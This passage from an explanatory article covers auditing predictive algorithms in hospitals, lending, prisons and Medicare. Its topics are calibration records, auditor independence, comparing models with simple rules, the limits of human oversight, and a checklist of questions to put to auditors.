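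On October 28, 2026, the government's health technology office, ONC (formerly ASTP), published the HTI-5 rule, which ends this requirement on December 28. The rule also ends suppliers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools (National Law Review, *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*).

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) agrees about clinicians but argues that the disclosures mattered most to the hospital teams that buy and govern these tools. The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the requirement, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. ONC may revisit AI oversight in its next rule. For now, the hospitals have the better argument, because a committee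 can use a disclosure as a record of what the supplier promised, even if no doctor reads it.

Hospitals can still demand the same 31 facts in their purchase contracts, and Nonalgorithmic advises them to ask for them again at every update. They will probably have to pay for any checks themselves. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that ONC assumes suppliers will invest their savings from the rule instead of cutting prices.

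TRIPOD+AI (2024), by Gary Collins, Karel Moons and colleagues, is a 27-item checklist for published studies of clinical prediction models. Researchers who follow it state how they measured performance (for example, calibration) and report results for important subgroups. It has no legal force, and a supplier that never publishes an evaluation can ignore it. Kopanitsa writes that such standards offer limited guidance on detecting and managing a decline in performance after deployment.

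The law behind PATTERN, the federal prisons' risk tool, is stricter than any of these because it requires annual validation and publication of the results.

### The records an audit needs

A calibration audit does not require the model's code or training data. The auditor needs only the predictions, the outcomes and some facts about each case, so a supplier's trade secrets are a weak reason to refuse one. In the example of emergency returns, a complete record for one patient might contain:

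- the prediction as issued: 34%, on March 12 at 2:05 p.m., from version 2.1 of the model
- the action: no follow-up visit, although the threshold was 30%, because the patient was moving to a nursing home
- the outcome: an emergency return on March 25
- group membership: female, aged 71.

The version number lets the auditor distinguish drift from deliberate changes. Kopanitsa excluded systems whose developers often retrained them or changed their thresholds, because those changes would have been hard to distinguish from deterioration. An overseer can't exclude the hospital's own system, so they need a dated list of every change to the model and its threshold.

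An audit can sometimes reach a conclusion even when outcomes are missing. Suppose a model predicted that 280 of 1,000 patients would return. The auditor finds 200 returns but cannot trace 50 patients. Even if all 50 returned, the total would be 250, so the model still predicted too many. If the auditor could not trace 100 patients, the total could be anywhere from 200 to 300, and the auditor would have to make an assumption about those patients to judge whether the model predicted too many returns.

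Group membership can be harder to obtain. Outside mortgage lending, American lenders generally may not ask applicants their race, so auditors often estimate it from names and addresses. Errors in these estimates make differences between groups look smaller. Suppose a model predicts 30% for two groups of equal size, and the actual rates are 20% and 30%. If the auditor assigns a fifth of each group to the other, the measured rates are 22% and 28%, so the gap shrinks from ten percentage points to six.

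The log of actions is the record organisations are most likely to lack. Without it, an auditor cannot tell whether the model overestimated the risk or staff prevented the events. ONC kept a requirement that certified software let hospitals collect feedback on alerts based on fixed clinical rules, including the action taken, the user and the date. The requirement does not cover predictive tools, but a hospital could ask its supplier for an export of the same details for those tools.

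### Who should carry out the audit

The Federal Reserve's guidance uses the term "effective challenge" for criticism of a model by people with enough expertise to understand it, independence to be objective, and standing to get it changed. Suppliers, the organisations that use their models, and outsiders each tend to lack at least one of these.

A supplier has the expertise and can fix the model. It can also pool records from many customers, which helps when a single hospital has too few events. But it has a commercial interest in the result and may choose a convenient definition of the outcome. How to define the outcome was a large part of the dispute over Epic's sepsis model. The supplier may also not know what staff did after each prediction.

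A hospital or bank that uses a model has the outcomes and knows its own procedures. It can choose the definition that matches its purpose and can stop using the model. However, the managers who bought the model may not want to learn that it works badly, and many smaller organisations have no statistician. The bank regulators write that the quality of a validation depends on its rigour, not on the reviewers' position in the organisation. That is reasonable for a large bank with several teams of analysts, but a separate reviewer matters more in a small hospital where the same three people bought, run and check the model.

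An outsider has less reason to protect the model but depends on others for data. PATTERN's consultants work under contract to the National Institute of Justice, which is in the same department as the prisons, and they analyse data from the prison service's research office. Even this partial independence helped. The scoring errors that led to PATTERN being rebuilt came to light after an independent review of the data and code used to develop it. Overseers do not need the code to measure calibration, but they can use it to find out why a score is wrong.

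An auditor's independence achieves less if the client can keep the result private. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, is testing a programme called WISeR in six states, in which companies use AI to help decide in advance whether it should pay for a treatment. In the first three months, Medicare's administrators sent compliance demands to four of the six companies over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. They did not announce this, and according to Nonalgorithmic, the public learned of it from records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit.

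A sensible arrangement for a hospital is to keep the records itself and hire an outsider to analyse them. The supplier can correct factual errors in the draft but should not be able to block the report. The contract should settle who may publish the results, so that this is decided before anyone knows whether they are good.

### Who supplies the alternatives

A comparison interface raises a similar question of independence, because whoever chooses the candidates influences the decision. A supplier will naturally show several versions of its own product. The overseer also needs to see how well the organisation's current practice performs, and how well it could do with a rule simple enough to write on a card.

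Suppose a hospital can visit 200 of 1,000 patients. It tests several ways of choosing them, using the records of past patients who received no visits. To test its current practice, it asks nurses to pick 200 patients from those records without seeing what happened to them afterward.

| Method | Patients among the 200 who returned |
|---|---|
| Supplier's model A | 100 |
| Supplier's model B | 96 |
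| Rule: most admissions in the past year | 92 |
| Nurses' choices | 85 |
| Random choice | about 40 |

A manager who saw only the two models' results would conclude that A is slightly better than B. The full table shows that A finds only eight more patients than a free rule, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The manager might then prefer the rule, or ask for a larger test before paying for either model.

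Simple rules sometimes predict about as well as complex models. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a model using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS. An interface that compared only different settings of COMPAS could not have revealed this. Developers may have good reasons to leave a simple rule out of a comparison, for instance if staff cannot apply it consistently, but they should state those reasons.

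### Can human oversight legitimise a flawed system?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies that let agencies use an algorithm if a person supervises it or makes the final decision. Research suggests that people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so Green argues that this safeguard often fails while making the algorithm seem safe enough to adopt. If someone is harmed, the blame tends to fall more on the official who accepted the recommendation than on the agency that bought the system or the company that built it.

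In experiments on miscalibration, most participants who had no feedback did not notice that an assistant was overconfident. An official who never learns how a system's predictions turned out is in much the same position, and neither training nor a right to override the system would provide that information.

Defenders of oversight can reply that human review sometimes changes many decisions. In Texas, the AI in the WISeR programme approved 62% of requests, and review by clinicians raised the share to 84%, which means they approved about 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. These figures do not show how often the clinicians were right, but without their review many more patients would have been refused. A human reviewer can also consider facts missing from the data, and gives the people affected someone to appeal to. The EU AI Act also has separate requirements for accuracy and monitoring,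 so it does not rely on human oversight alone.

The reply shows that human review can be worthwhile, but an agency still needs evidence that its own reviewers help. Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, show that the planned oversight works, and submit both arguments to public review before they adopt the system.

A log of overrides provides some of this evidence, and an agency that doesn't keep one cannot show that its human oversight is a safeguard. Suppose staff override 80 of a model's yes-or-no recommendations. If 50 overrides correct a mistake and 30 introduce one, the staff remove 20 mistakes overall. If the numbers are reversed, they add 20. The overseer would also have to weigh how serious each kind of mistake is and check that the decisions did not change the outcomes.

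### Questions to put to an auditor

An overseer needs no statistical training to ask these questions, and an auditor should be able to answer all of them in plain language.

| Question | What a good answer contains |
|---|---|
| What exactly did you count as the event? | A definition and time window written before the analysis, and how they differ from what the organisation really cares about |
| Are these the predictions that staff saw? | Confirmation that they come from the original logs, with dates, model versions and the number of cases without a known outcome |
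| How many separate people and events did you have? | Both numbers, ideally at least 200 events, and the size of error that the audit could have missed |
| Of 100 people with a predicted risk near our threshold, how many had the event? | A number with its range of uncertainty, and whether the error would change decisions |
| For which groups are the predictions wrong? | Results for groups chosen in advance, the size of each group, and how the auditor knew who belonged to it |
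| Who is missing from the data? | A description of people whose outcomes nobody could observe, such as refused applicants, and how they might change the result |
| What did staff do after each prediction? | A count of actions and overrides, and whether the actions could have changed the outcomes |
| Is the model better than what we do now, or than a simple rule? | A comparison on the same cases, at a threshold that reflects the real harms and benefits |
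| Who paid you, and who could change your report? | The names of the client and the data supplier, any ties to the developer, and the terms for publication |
| When should we check again, and what result should make us stop? | A date, a limit set in advance, and the name of the person who will act on it |
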